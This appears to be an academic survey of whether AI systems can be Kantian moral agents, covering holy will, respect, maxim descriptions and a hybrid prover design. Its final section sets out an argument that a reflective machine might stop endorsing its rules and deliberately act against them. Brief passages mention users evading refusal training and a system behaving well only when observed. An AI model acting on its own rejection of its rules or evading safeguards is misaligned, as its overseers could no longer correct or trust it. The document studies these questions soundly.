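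One reply comes from Kant's own account of a *holy will*, such as God's, which has no inclinations that conflict with the moral law. In a passage that Manna and Nath quote, he writes that for such a will "no imperatives are valid; the ought is out of place here". But it is still a will, and Kant calls it absolutely good. A machine's lack of temptation may therefore show only that it is under no imperative. It would have no duties in the human sense, but its conduct could still be right.

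In *Could an AI follow the moral law?*, Whyman thinks Kant's account allows for an AI that is a better moral agent than any human, because Kant treats instinct and desire as clouding moral knowledge. Whyman sees this as a reason to prefer the philosopher Mary Midgley's view that reason is part of an animal's life.

Philosophers also dispute whether responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. Benossi and Bernecker recall an example by Harry Frankfurt. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and has set up a device that will make Jones decide to kill him if Jones seems likely to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to kill Smith, so the device never operates. Many philosophers think Jones is responsible, although he could not have avoided the killing. This weakens Tonkens's claim, but it doesn't show that a machine that never decides anything could be responsible, because Jones is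 responsible for a decision he made himself.

Chakraborty and Bhuyan concede that a system that learns from its dealings with people might acquire practical reason and base its moral decisions on it. They still deny that it would have a will, because it would not have struggled with inclination. That denial is hard to defend as a reading of Kant, who wrote that "the will is nothing other than practical reason". If the system has practical reason, it has a will, and if no inclination opposes its reason, it has something like a holy will.

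Perhaps they mean only that the system could learn to produce the right verdicts. Earlier in the paper they say that artificial agents lack the practical reasoning in which respect for the law moves someone to act. But then the system's problem is that its verdicts do not move it in the right way, and giving it temptations would not solve that.

Many machines break rules. Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, and users still find wordings that get round the training. Benossi and Bernecker point out that a self-driving car can face a conflict between protecting human life and a lower-level rule about passengers' comfort. They conclude that robots, if they were moral agents, would resemble humans more than angels. Only a machine that follows its rules without fail, as R1 would if its machinery worked, cannot break them. But the car isn't tempted either. It gives comfort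 some weight, whereas a tempted person can know that her comfort should not count and still want to give in to it.

Even if temptation is not required, a machine that always did the right thing would not have a holy will, Bojanowski argues in *Is Perfect AI Angelic?*. The contribution belongs to the Kantian section that the European Consortium for Political Research announced for its September 2026 conference in Kraków (ECPR, 2025). Manna and Nath had allowed that AI systems act in accordance with duty, as Kant's shopkeeper does, but Bojanowski denies even this. The shopkeeper is conscious of the moral law whatever his motive, and people who break it are conscious of breaking it. A holy being also understands the law as a norm, although it does not experience it as a constraint. An AI that lacked this understanding would be a "shmoral" agent, with a substitute for morality. Like Pavlov's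 dog, it would have been conditioned to do what *we* regard as universalizable.

This explains why perfect behaviour is not enough for a holy will. It is less clear that today's systems lack the necessary understanding. Bojanowski argues that they lack it because they work by statistical patterns and correlations, but this describes their mechanism, and a description of a person's neurons would not mention understanding either. He limits the argument to current neural networks and excludes artificial general intelligence, so he does not claim that every possible machine would be a shmoral agent.

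### Respect for the law

Schönecker agrees that a computer could run a universalization test, but he doubts that it could understand that the result binds it. On his reading of Kant, reason tells us *what* we ought to do, but we learn *that* we ought to do it through the feeling of respect. He cites a note in which Kant says, "What I immediately recognize as a law for me, I cognize with respect". The nurse can work out that a false promise fails the test as she might work out a chess problem. She grasps that the result applies to her when she feels that her wish to get away counts for less than her word.

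He uses Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary to show that computers have no feelings. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like, so the physical facts must leave out some aspect of experience.

1. Feelings are experiences, so there is something it is like to have them.
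2. We can know everything about what a computer is made of and how it works, and there is nothing it is like to be one.
3. So computers have no feelings, including respect.
4. Without respect, nobody can understand the categorical imperative.
5. So computers cannot understand it, and they have no practical reason.

Mary's story does not support step 2. Before she left the room, she knew every physical fact about other people's brains and still didn't know what their experiences were like. If physical facts leave out experience, an engineer could likewise know every physical fact about a computer and miss any experiences it had, so those facts couldn't show that it had none.

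Schönecker concedes that if minds evolved out of matter, one could in principle arise in a computer. He thinks this very unlikely, because even a single living cell is extremely complex, whereas a computer is so primitive that we have no more reason to attribute a mind to it than to a sewing machine. The comparison is a poor one, because a language model can discuss whether it ought to keep a promise and a sewing machine can't, though whether this ability is evidence of feeling is a separate question.

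He has a further argument that would exclude all machines. He says that even a computer with feelings could not feel respect, because respect comes from reason and reason is not physical. This argument has the same weakness as his argument about freedom. If reason is not physical, we can't tell whether a being has reason by looking at what it is made of.

In *On the Impossibility of Kantbots*, Hanna also aims to rule out every possible machine. He argues that human consciousness is the form of a whole living body in its surroundings, and that looking for it in the brain alone is like looking for a university in its administration building. He concludes that only animals can be conscious, so no digital computer could have feelings, free will or the capacity to act. But even if he is right about humans, it does not follow that nothing else could be conscious. Hanna treats extending the explanation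 beyond humans as a separate problem, and describing the human case does not solve it.

Another response is that moral agents may not need feelings. Benossi and Bernecker observe that psychopaths may be responsible for what they do despite a missing or faulty emotional life, while babies have normal emotions and are not responsible for anything. (Semler thinks psychopaths may not be responsible.) Fedotova answers that feeling is necessary for moral agency, though not sufficient, because the moral law produces respect in anyone who is aware of it. On this view, a being that never felt respect could not have the moral law.

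This can't be true of every moral being Kant describes, because God has no sensibility and feels no respect, but has a perfectly good will. Schönecker admits that it is not easy to say how a holy will could act for the sake of the moral law without such a feeling. Respect may therefore be the way the law affects beings like us, who have bodies and wants, rather than something every moral agent must have. Benossi and Bernecker require only that a robot that can go against practical reason have "some way for the moral law to bind" it. In the care home robot, this might be a state that made it leave the linen cupboard because it had promised to come back, even when its other goals favoured staying. Schönecker's argument depends on the claim that the robot would have to *feel* something, which he has not established.

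### The "I will"

Kant said that the thought "I think" must be able to accompany everything I represent to myself. Many perceptions make up one experience because I can bring them together and recognize them all as mine. Jo argues in *Can AI Will?* that action needs something similar, called *practical apperception*.

A nurse may want to go home, keep her word and get something to eat. On Kant's view, she makes one of these desires her reason for acting by adopting it into a maxim, rather than simply being pushed by the strongest, and she could say "I will" of the result. Jo thinks an AI system, however intelligent, would have to do the same to be a moral agent. It would need to form its own desires, ascribe them to itself from a first-person point of view, and actually want whatever it calculated to be desirable.

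Suppose the care home robot's planner scores the promise at 0.4 and the linen at 0.6, and the robot stays with the linen. The planner has combined the scores, but it is hard to identify anyone who decided. Schönecker makes a similar point about thinking but draws a different conclusion. Thinking requires combining information, and he suspects that a control unit could do this without being aware of itself, so a computer might think without an "I". A control unit could also rank the robot's goals. Jo claims that ranking does not amount to an act of will, which seems right, since a thermostat with two settings also ranks them.

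It is harder to say what would count as willing. A language model can easily produce the sentence "I want to keep my promise", so the words alone are poor evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the system gave up another goal to keep the promise, and if it later treated a failure to keep it as its own. It is also unclear who the "I" would be, because a single model can carry on thousands of conversations at once, each with different aims that may have no connection to those in the others.

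Jo's condition would exclude any machine that has goals only in the sense that a planner does, but not one that had desires and could take responsibility for them. Jo presents it as a condition that AI systems do not yet meet. It is also more basic than temptation or respect, because a holy will, which is never tempted and feels no respect, still wills something.

### May anyone build a Kantian machine?

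Tonkens thought Kantian ethics would forbid engineers to build a truly Kantian machine, even if they could. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents Tonkens's argument as a dilemma. If the engineers fail, the machine has no autonomy and will always need human direction. If they succeed, they have violated the categorical imperative by treating a being with a will of its own merely as a means. They would also owe it respect and rights like those of humans, which Tonkens assumed they would not want to grant.

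The engineers' aims also conflict. Tonkens took the goal of machine ethics to be a machine that always acts ethically, but an agent that was free in his Kantian sense could sometimes act wrongly. His example of an unfree machine is a military robot that cannot hold its fire when it receives sound orders to shoot. Fedotova thinks this conflict is the real difficulty. People want artificial moral agents so that machines will not do wrong, and building one that could do wrong would therefore be pointless rather than immoral.

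White argues, against Tonkens, that we are morally required to create fully autonomous machines. He compares engineers to parents, who are responsible for how they raise their children. He traces autonomy to the Greek cities that lived by their own customs instead of laws imposed from outside. On this view, being autonomous involves belonging to a community and sharing its ends. A machine of the right kind could belong to such a community, and its members would then have to grant it rights.

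The comparison with parents answers the first charge. A couple who have a second child partly to give the first a playmate do not treat the second child *merely* as a means if they also let her have a life and purposes of her own. Likewise, a company could build an autonomous machine to work in a care home without wronging it, as long as the machine could refuse the work or leave. The company would wrong the machine if it gave it a will and then made sure it could never refuse. Few companies would want to sell a robot on these terms, which supports Tonkens's suspicion that machine ethicists do not really want Kantian agents.

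Given his assumptions, White is also correct that such machines would have rights, because Kant bases dignity on rational nature alone. But this doesn't oblige anyone to build them, since a machine that is never built has not been wronged. Benossi and Bernecker argue that we may even prevent robots from becoming moral persons. We may not do this to children, who already have the beginnings of practical reason, but robots have none. Robots don't even have preferences of their own and the ability to act on them, as animals do. This argument would not permit stopping the development of a machine that already had some practical reason, because that machine would be more like the child.

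Fedotova criticizes White for not asking whether a machine could be autonomous at all. If it could not, there would be no one to wrong and no duty to create anyone, so Tonkens's dilemma would not arise.

### Kantian rules without a Kantian agent

In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) accepts that AI systems are not moral agents but argues that they can still follow Kantian rules. She distinguishes two kinds of freedom that Kant requires, *negative* freedom, which is not being determined by outside causes, and *positive* freedom, which is the ability to govern oneself by one's own reason. She says AI systems have neither, because their architecture, training data and programmed objectives determine what they do.

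Sanwoolu's main example is a child who tells the truth because their parents forbid lying, without understanding why honesty matters. The child does the right thing and acts on a moral principle, but is not yet a full moral agent. In the same way, a machine could act on principles that it cannot adopt for itself. Sanwoolu adds that causing harm does not make something a moral agent, a point Semler makes with the example of a patch of ice.

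Sanwoolu reports that Talbot and colleagues start from the same point but conclude that we should not hold AI systems to duty-based standards at all, because only moral agents can have duties. Sanwoolu replies that we can constrain a machine morally without holding it accountable. The machine would simulate forming a maxim and testing whether it could be a universal law, and its developers would judge it by whether it kept to the results.

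She uses Kant's first formula because the others refer more directly to humanity, autonomy and the will. But the first formula also depends on what you can *will*, and if the machine wills nothing, it is unclear whose will the test concerns. The simplest answer is that the machine should check whether a person in its position could will the maxim. If the care home robot were considering a soothing promise it wouldn't keep, it could work out that nobody could will that everyone make such promises, and so not make it. The verdict would be correct even though the robot had willed nothing.

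Fedotova would rather have machines follow the law. She thinks they carry a kind of borrowed human will, which is enough for legal conduct but not for moral conduct. She also thinks developers who choose a moral principle for a machine may be making decisions they have no right to make, such as whom a car should run over. But the law leaves a lot out. It probably doesn't forbid a robot from breaking a promise to a patient who is afraid of the dark, and Sanwoolu wants Kant's test for cases like this.

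The test gives useful results only if the maxim mentions the facts that matter, such as the patient's fear and the robot's promise. Sanwoolu believes language models can pick out such facts because transformers, the networks they run on, process each part of a text in relation to the rest.

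## Can a rule-follower tell which features of a case matter?

Olson's logic and Singh's theorem prover both start from a maxim that somebody has already put into words. Every act has many true descriptions, so the choice of words can determine the verdict before the test begins.

### One act, many descriptions

Olson returns to Karli, the job candidate who plans to murder her rival Jan. Killing Jan also destroys a collection of cells, and under that description the maxim may pass. In the original proof, the universal law led somebody to murder Karli. The new law only requires everyone who wants a secure job to destroy some collection of cells, which a rival can do by scratching his elbow. Nobody has to kill Karli, so no contradiction follows, even though Karli murders Jan. Olson accepts that choosing the right description may still require moral intuition.

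The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised this problem in 1958. *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* (O'Neill, 2004) quotes her complaint that Kant's rule is "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down, which pumps poisoned water into a house and kills the war criminals who live there. A maxim of moving one's arm passes Kant's rule because everyone could act on it without contradiction, but a maxim of poisoning people may well fail.

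O'Neill points out that almost any ethical theory faces this difficulty, since almost all judge acts under some description. The hospital robots with a fixed ethical code face it too. Before a prover can apply a ban on ending life support, someone must decide whether the ban covers unplugging the machine for a few seconds to change a fuse.

An agent can exploit this freedom by tailoring a maxim until it passes. Singh's example is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." If everyone adopted this maxim, only people called John Doe would lie. Lenders would keep trusting nearly everyone, so the lie would still work and the maxim passes. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring, but the cells example shows that an agent can get the same result by redescribing the act.

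A poor description can also condemn something harmless. Singh mentions critics who think Kant's test forbids a man from marrying another man, because people would stop having children if all men did this. Kantians answer that his real maxim is to marry the man he loves, which everyone in love with a man could adopt. To arrive at that maxim, a machine would have to know that people usually marry for love.

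This answer assumes that only one of the descriptions is the agent's maxim. Singh treats a maxim as the principle people understand themselves to be acting on. If John Doe would tell the same lie under any other name, his name is not part of his maxim. Hooker and Kim made the same reply about the ambulance siren. With a machine, an engineer could check this by changing the name and running the program again.

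The reply deals with insincere maxims but not with sincere ones that leave out what matters most. A guard may honestly think of his work as keeping a queue moving and never consider that the people in it are thirsty.

### Rules for applying rules

Adding a rule that states what every maxim must mention could never be enough. Kant explained why in *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). A rule is general, so something has to determine whether a particular case falls under it. If that takes a second rule, then applying the second rule takes a third, and so on without end.

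Suppose the care home robot has the rule "If a patient is frightened, say so in the maxim." One patient insists she is fine but is gripping the bed rail. A second rule could count gripping the rail as a sign of fear. But she might only be steadying herself, so the robot would need a third rule to tell a frightened grip from a steadying one.

Kant concluded that judgement is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". A physician might know the rules of medicine well enough to teach them and still make mistakes in applying them. *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens* (Dunn, 2026) describes a doctor who has the concept of typhoid but cannot recognize a patient who has it. Kant called this lack of judgement stupidity and thought it had no cure.

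The regress shows that at some point an agent must respond to a case without consulting a further rule. A computer can do this. When a processor adds two numbers, its circuits change state without looking up a rule for applying the rules of addition. A machine can therefore stop the regress, but its response might be wrong. For example, a robot that treated every grip as a sign of fear would not need a third rule, but it would often misread the grip.

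Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement, and called them its "go-cart", meaning a frame that helps toddlers learn to walk. On this view, a system trained on many cases has a better chance of learning to judge than one given only a list of rules. But Kant also warned that people who rely on examples may come to use rules as formulas, without grasping the principle behind them.

### What the agent brings to the test

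In Barbara Herman's account, children learn *rules of moral salience* through moral training. These rules make certain features of a situation stand out as needing attention, but don't tell people what to do. Someone with a normal upbringing notices that what she is about to say would deceive a friend, so she includes the deception in her maxim. The universal-law test then determines whether she may say it.

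O'Neill asks how much we still need Kant's test once we have applied these rules. We probably still need it to some extent, because noticing that a statement is false doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Jokes can be false too, and the test is meant to distinguish them from lies.

Her other question, what shows that the rules pick out the features that matter, is harder to answer. Herman traces the rules to the moral law, but Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, finds little support for this in Kant's text. If the rules come only from upbringing, they can be as bad as the society that teaches them. A child raised among slave owners might learn to notice damage to property and overlook a slave's grief. A machine that learned what matters from people's writing could learn to overlook the same things.

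As Vaccarino Bremner presents it, O'Neill's own solution is to separate noticing from deciding. Practical judgement concerns an act that nobody has performed yet, so there is no particular act to describe. Seeing that some children are bullying another is a judgement about how things are, and the practical question of whether to step in comes afterwards.

Vaccarino Bremner replies that noticing and practical judgement are not so separate, because someone who sees bullying rather than teasing already has a good idea of what to do. O'Neill herself accepts that a person who fails to notice the bullying cannot consider whether to stop it. A machine therefore has to be able to notice such things whether or not noticing is part of practical judgement.

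Vaccarino Bremner's proposal draws on Kant's distinction between *determining* judgement, in which we ask whether a case fits a concept we already have, and *reflective* judgement, in which we have only the case and must find a concept for it. O'Neill gives the example of someone who sees a bird and either checks whether it is a chaffinch or tries to work out what sort of bird it is. Vaccarino Bremner thinks people form maxims partly through reflective judgement, so an unexpected feature of a case can lead them to revise a principle they already hold.

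Sanwoolu applies this to a promise to give Toby $5,000. The agent begins with the maxim of always keeping promises. She then considers that she promised under duress, revises the maxim to allow breaking such promises, and tests the new version.

There must already have been some basis for singling out the duress, though, because the promise had countless other features, such as the day of the week on which she made it. Vaccarino Bremner answers that principles guide us in judging which features are salient, even as those features lead us to revise the principles. This is plausible here, because if the point of promising is to let people rely on commitments others freely make, duress matters and the day of the week doesn't. But an agent could draw that conclusion only if she understood the point of the rule as well as its wording.

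### Uncodifiable and uncomputable

Some philosophers think no set of principles could ever capture what this kind of understanding provides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes it as a prominent position that the considerations relevant to moral reasoning are not codifiable. John McDowell, for example, describes moral judgement as "a capacity to read the details of situations". Jonathan Dancy's *particularism* holds that the same feature can count against an act in one case and in its favour in another. Vaccarino Bremner gives Dancy's example:

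1. If you are causing someone pain, you are doing something wrong.
2. If the pain is a legal punishment for a recognized offence, you are not.
3. If the court convicted that person unjustly, you are doing something wrong after all.

A non-monotonic logic can represent these three steps as a rule, an exception and an exception to the exception. But there could always be a fourth step. Perhaps the punishment is legal but cruel, or the prisoner has asked for it in place of a longer sentence. If the list has no end, programmers can't write it out in advance, and someone has to notice each new feature when it turns up.

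Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that computers cannot make moral judgements, because moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules and computers can only follow rules. Many defenders of principles would accept some form of the first premise. Dunn notes that O'Neill and Herman, who both defend a Kantian ethics of principles, deny that the categorical imperative is an algorithm for making decisions.

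The argument is weak because its premises use "rule" in different senses. In the first, a rule is a principle that someone could state and use as a guide, such as "do not cause pain except as a legal punishment". In the second, it is an instruction for processing data. A neural network that recognizes chaffinches in photographs follows instructions to multiply and add numbers, but nobody has to be able to state the principle by which it distinguishes a chaffinch from a sparrow. Moral relevance might likewise be computable even if it cannot be codified.

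To exclude computers altogether, the critics would have to show that no computation could match good moral judgement. That would be a surprising claim about human brains too, and particularists do not need to make it, because their view is about what principles can capture. Singh notes that some researchers have tried to automate particularism.

This shows only that a computer could have the ability. Learning without explicit principles also has a drawback. Singh discusses Delphi, a 2021 system trained on human moral judgements. Early versions told users that they should commit genocide if it made everyone happy. Delphi had no explicit ethical theory, so nobody could trace the verdict to a premise and correct it.

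### Do transformers have practical judgement?

Sanwoolu accepts that AI systems lack practical judgement in Kant's sense, but argues that a mechanism in transformers called *self-attention* plays the same role. As the network processes a word, it calculates how much each of the other words should affect that word's interpretation, and it repeats this over many layers. For example, "speak" helps the network interpret "lies" as falsehoods in "Speak no lies", while "down" helps it interpret "lies" as reclines in "He lies down".

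She compares this with Kant's account of judgement as bringing a particular case under a general concept. In both cases, the system or person uses context to work out which category something belongs to. She argues that if a transformer can do this for a word, it may be able to place acts under maxims in a similar way.

The comparison with self-attention establishes very little about morality, because the mechanism is too general to explain judgement. It lets a network give some parts of its input more weight than others, but training determines which parts. A transformer trained only on chess games also uses self-attention, and nobody would expect it to detect that a patient is frightened.

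A better argument for Sanwoolu's conclusion starts from the training data. People often write about what they think matters in a situation, in novels, court judgments, advice columns and quarrels. A network that learns to predict such writing has to keep track of the features people treat as important, and may pick up something like Herman's rules of moral salience. This would make it sensitive to what people *treat* as relevant, which is also all a child gets from her upbringing at first.

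Sanwoolu tried this out on Gemini, Google's language model, in 2024. She told it that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked it to state his maxim as a Kantian would and say whether it could be universalized. Gemini first suggested that Harry's maxim was to use an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy, which it said could not be a universal law. When she asked for other possible maxims, it gave three more:

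- To use whatever appliances are available, however inefficient. Gemini said this probably fails.
- To use this oven because he can't afford a better one. Gemini said this might pass or fail, depending on the wording and the context.
- To use it just this once, while working towards a more sustainable solution. Gemini said this was more likely to pass.

Sanwoolu treats the second maxim as a simulation of sensitivity to morally relevant facts because it takes poverty into account. But she did not say in her question that Harry was poor. Gemini identified a fact that would matter if true, which is useful, but it had no information about whether it was true. A careful human adviser would have asked Harry why he used that oven.

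The third maxim has a different problem, which is that "just this once", like John Doe's name, narrows it until hardly anything follows from universalizing it. Gemini also added the assumption that Harry planned to do better in future. The verdicts on the same act ranged from forbidden to probably permitted because of details that the model had supplied.

This was a single conversation with Gemini, which nobody had trained to apply Kant's test, so it is weak evidence about what later systems can do. Sanwoolu says it is "not evidence of deliberative moral judgment", and that Gemini's reasoning about depleted resources was more about consequences than about what a person can will.

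She suggests improving on this through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The system would watch a Kantian agent and learn to form maxims as that agent does. But Kant's honest shopkeeper and his self-interested one charge the same prices, so the system could not tell from their behaviour which maxim each was acting on. The training data would have to include the agent's reasons, and somebody would have to judge whether those reasons mentioned the features that matter.

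### A language model in front of a prover

If learned models read situations well and provers draw conclusions well, combining them is natural. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson proposed a hybrid in which machine learning supplies only facts.

Singh sketches an "ethics engine" in which learning could play a larger role. It would have three parts: an input parser that turns a situation into a maxim, the theorem prover that tests the maxim, and an output parser that turns the verdict into an action. Singh built only the prover, but suggests that machine learning might help produce the maxims. In one of Singh's examples, a drone must decide whether to bomb a weapons factory next to a hospital, where shrapnel is likely to hurt civilians. If the parser leaves "next to a hospital" out of the maxim, the prover has no information about the people in the hospital.

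A language model could serve as the input parser. Suppose the care home robot uses one, together with a repaired version of Singh's prover. When the patient who is afraid of the dark asks it to come back, it doesn't plan to return, but it could calm her by saying "I'll be back at ten." The prover has two background facts:

- **F1.** A promise to return calms a patient only if she believes it.
- **F2.** If all carers make upset patients promises to return that they don't mean to keep, no upset patient believes such promises.

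Suppose the language model drafts this maxim: "When a patient is upset, I will promise to return, though I don't intend to, in order to calm her." The prover reasons as follows.

1. All carers make such promises whenever a patient is upset (the universal law).
2. No upset patient believes a promise to return (from 1 and F2).
3. The promise does not calm the patient (from 2 and F1).
4. The act no longer achieves its purpose, so the maxim is prohibited.

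Suppose the model drafts a different maxim: "When a patient is upset, I will say something soothing in order to calm her." The universal law is that all carers say soothing things to upset patients. This law doesn't imply that anyone makes a false promise, so F2 doesn't apply and the prover cannot derive that the purpose fails. If the system permits whatever passes the test, the robot may say soothing things, including "I'll be back at ten."

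Both drafts accurately describe the same remark, and the prover used the same facts and made no mistake either time. The verdict depended on whether the language model mentioned the promise.

The output parser matters too. Dunn argues that practical reason settles which types of act are permissible, while practical judgement picks a particular act of a permissible type. The second draft permits soothing remarks in general, and the output parser has to choose one. A system with better judgement might tell the patient that it can't come at ten but will leave a lamp on.

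A third draft is harder to assess. Suppose this patient has severe memory loss, and the model writes: "When an upset patient will soon forget what I said, I will promise to return, without meaning to, in order to calm her." If all carers did this, such patients would still believe them because they would not remember the broken promises, so the maxim passes. Unlike John Doe's name, the memory loss is part of the reason for the lie, since it explains why the lie keeps working. Some people would think the lie kind, and others would say it takes advantage of someone who can't protect herself. The prover can't help settle this, because it checks only whether the promise would still calm the patient.

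Asking the language model for several drafts does not solve the problem. If the robot may act when *any* true draft passes, it can always look for a convenient one. If *every* true draft must pass, the test will rule out harmless acts, such as going for a swim at seven because the pool is quiet then. The system therefore has to choose among the drafts, which takes the same judgement as writing them.

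Engineers could add a second model to check whether a draft has left out anything important. This would probably catch some errors, including a missing promise. But the second model could also overlook something, and so could a third model that checked the second. This is Kant's regress again, with models in place of rules, and it ends when the designers decide to trust one model's reading of the case.

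The prover is still useful because it leaves a record. A nurse who reads the second draft can see that it doesn't mention a promise, which would be harder to discover if the model had produced only a verdict. But she notices the omission only because she knows what the robot said to the patient and realizes that it matters.

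## Could a system be a moral agent without Kantian autonomy?

Anyone who rejects Kant's account of the will needs another account of what makes a being a moral agent. The main alternatives base moral agency on certain kinds of behaviour, responsiveness to reasons, feelings, or a place among people who hold one another responsible. A language model could qualify as a moral agent under one of these accounts but not under another.

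### Agency without a mind

The least demanding account comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They defend what they call "mind-less morality", in which an agent can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. Whether something is an agent depends on the *level of abstraction*, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to describe. At the chosen level, an agent must have three properties:

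- *Interactivity*: it responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- *Autonomy*: it can change state without a stimulus.
- *Adaptability*: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy here is close to the engineering sense of the word and has little to do with Kant. Morality is defined as a threshold on the features at that level. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

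A thermostat that learns its owner's habits has all three properties if an observer describes only the room's temperature and whether the heating is on. It is interactive because it turns the heating on when the room gets cold, autonomous because it sometimes turns the heating off with no change in temperature, and adaptable because it revises its pattern after a few weeks. If the threshold is that an elderly woman's bedroom must never fall below sixteen degrees, the thermostat counts as evil if the room falls below that on a single night.

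The usual objection is that this admits too much. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, points out that tornadoes also operate without human help. This objection works against the second property alone, but a tornado probably lacks the third. The thermostat is a better counterexample because it has all three, and hardly anyone would say it had wronged the woman. The threshold is also too strict for people, since a single lapse would make anyone evil.

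The answer can also change with how the system is described. An engineer whose description includes the thermostat's learning program sees one fixed set of rules, so at that level the thermostat isn't adaptable. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents. It also examines whether an agent that rewrites its own program could ever free its designer from responsibility.

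Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, apply the three criteria to current AI and conclude that it fails them. They argue that a bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive, whereas AI systems pursue objectives that people have set and don't learn from experience as they go. But they read the criteria more strictly than Floridi and Sanders define them. Under the original definitions, whether a language model meets the criteria depends on the level at which it is described. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so at that level it doesn't adapt. At the level of the conversation, a user can change how it responds to all later questions by telling it to answer them in French. If it also works through a long task without further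 prompts, it seems to meet all three criteria.

This is useful for monitoring hospital software for harm without first settling whether the software has beliefs. Floridi and Sanders call an agent *accountable* if it is the source of some good or evil, and say that responsibility also requires the right intentional states. Véliz replies that being a moral agent just means being responsible for one's moral actions, but Semler's distinction between doing wrong and deserving blame allows for moral agents that aren't responsible. Still, even the weaker of Semler's two kinds of agent needs moral concepts and the ability to act on beliefs and intentions, and the three properties guarantee neither.

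### Conforming and adhering

A self-driving car that stops at red lights conforms to a norm. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that an accountable agent must also *adhere* to norms, which takes a commitment to them. This gives four cases:

- An agent that is committed to a norm and complies with it deserves praise.
- An agent that is committed to it and violates it is, on the face of it, to blame.
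- A system that complies without being committed merely conforms, and deserves no praise.
- A system that violates the norm without being committed to it is incompetent, and nobody can hold it to account.

The fourth case needs some revision. A thief who knows that stealing is wrong but doesn't care lacks the commitment, so he would seem to escape blame. It would be better to ask whether he is *capable* of the commitment, and Fleig-Goldstein also describes responsibility in terms of that capacity.

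Fleig-Goldstein borrows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's idea that a committed person is ready to criticize herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short, and to try to do better. So someone can be committed to helping the poor while admitting that she doesn't do enough. Having a habit, or a tendency to acquire one, isn't enough for commitment. A person who would easily become addicted to social media doesn't necessarily think that she ought to use it.

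Fleig-Goldstein thinks that finding commitments inside the machine, perhaps as beliefs about what it ought to do, won't be feasible for the foreseeable future. Researchers have trained probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether it believes a sentence, but the probes failed after changes as simple as negation. The probabilities a model gives to its next words are no better, because they show what it is likely to output, whether that is a belief or a lie.

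Fleig-Goldstein therefore proposes a behavioural test. A system has a *meta-reflective capacity* toward a goal if, when its internal limits change, it changes how it thinks so that it keeps doing as well as its resources allow. Suppose the care home robot stores its promises to patients in memory, and a fault halves that memory. A robot that merely conforms might start forgetting promises, while a meta-reflective one might make fewer or ask a nurse to remind it. The strength of a system's commitment to a goal depends on which limits make it fail.

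Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for a commitment, but its sufficiency is doubtful. A chess program that adjusts its search perfectly whenever it has less memory would have this capacity with respect to winning, but it need not think that it ought to win. Similarly, the robot might protect its record of promises only because complaints lower its performance score. Cutting its memory would not reveal whether this was its reason, but someone could find out by checking whether it still kept its promises when nobody could complain.

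### Acting for moral reasons

On many accounts, a moral agent must do the right thing because of what makes it right. Semler asks in her thesis whether ChatGPT meets this condition when it declines to write something sexist. Developers train such models partly by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rank answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Semler concludes that ChatGPT at best acts in accordance with moral reasons, because it would have produced sexist answers if people had ranked those highly. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

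The man with the joke is thinking about the women's reaction when he decides, but the rankings don't show that ChatGPT does anything similar. They explain how the model came to behave as it does, and the second model normally plays no part once training is over. The origin of a principle doesn't show why someone acts on it now, as with the daughter whose father taught her honesty so that people would like her. To show that ChatGPT resembles the man, someone would need evidence that it is predicting approval as it answers.

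Semler's better argument is that children learn to reflect on what they were taught, while systems trained in this way don't seem able to. This is a claim about what particular systems can do, and her evidence comes from models from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't settle whether later models can.

Semler also considers a lower standard, from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, on which some machines act for reasons without having beliefs or desires. These machines look several steps ahead and choose the act they predict will bring the most reward over time, so the consequences of each act count for or against it. Semler allows that ChatGPT might qualify, since its training uses a model. But that model predicts human ratings rather than what will happen next, so it isn't the kind Butlin means. Even a machine that did look ahead would have reasons only relative to its goal, which might have nothing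 to do with morality.

### An agent that can reject the rules

Suppose engineers did build a machine that treated moral rules as reasons in their own right. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that they could no longer rely on it to behave well. The argument is aimed at machine ethicists who say that their ultimate goal is a morally praiseworthy machine:

1. An agent deserves moral praise only if it *endorses* the rules it follows. It must take them as valid in themselves, and not follow them because it fears punishment or because someone has hard-wired them.
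2. To endorse a rule, an agent must be able to reflect on its own beliefs and desires and judge whether they are good reasons for acting.
3. Such reflection can reveal that a system of moral rules is incomplete or incoherent.
4. The agent may then stop endorsing the rules and deliberately act against them.

This resembles the Kantian objection that a moral agent must be able to break the moral law, but it doesn't involve temptation. The care home robot might have one rule to keep patients' secrets and another to be honest with their families. After seeing the two rules conflict many times, it might conclude that whoever wrote them hadn't thought them through, and stop trusting both.

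The argument shows that a praiseworthy machine could reject its rules, not that it is likely to. A kind person can ask herself whether cruelty is wrong without her friends worrying about what she will conclude. The risk is greater with a machine because a company may run thousands of copies, and an argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade the rest.

Rejecting a rule isn't always a failure, since some rules are bad. But when a robot rejects one, its owners may not be able to tell whether it has found a flaw in the rule or made a mistake. A developer who ensures that no argument can move a model from its rules makes the model more reliable, but on Podschwadek's account can no longer claim that it deserves praise.

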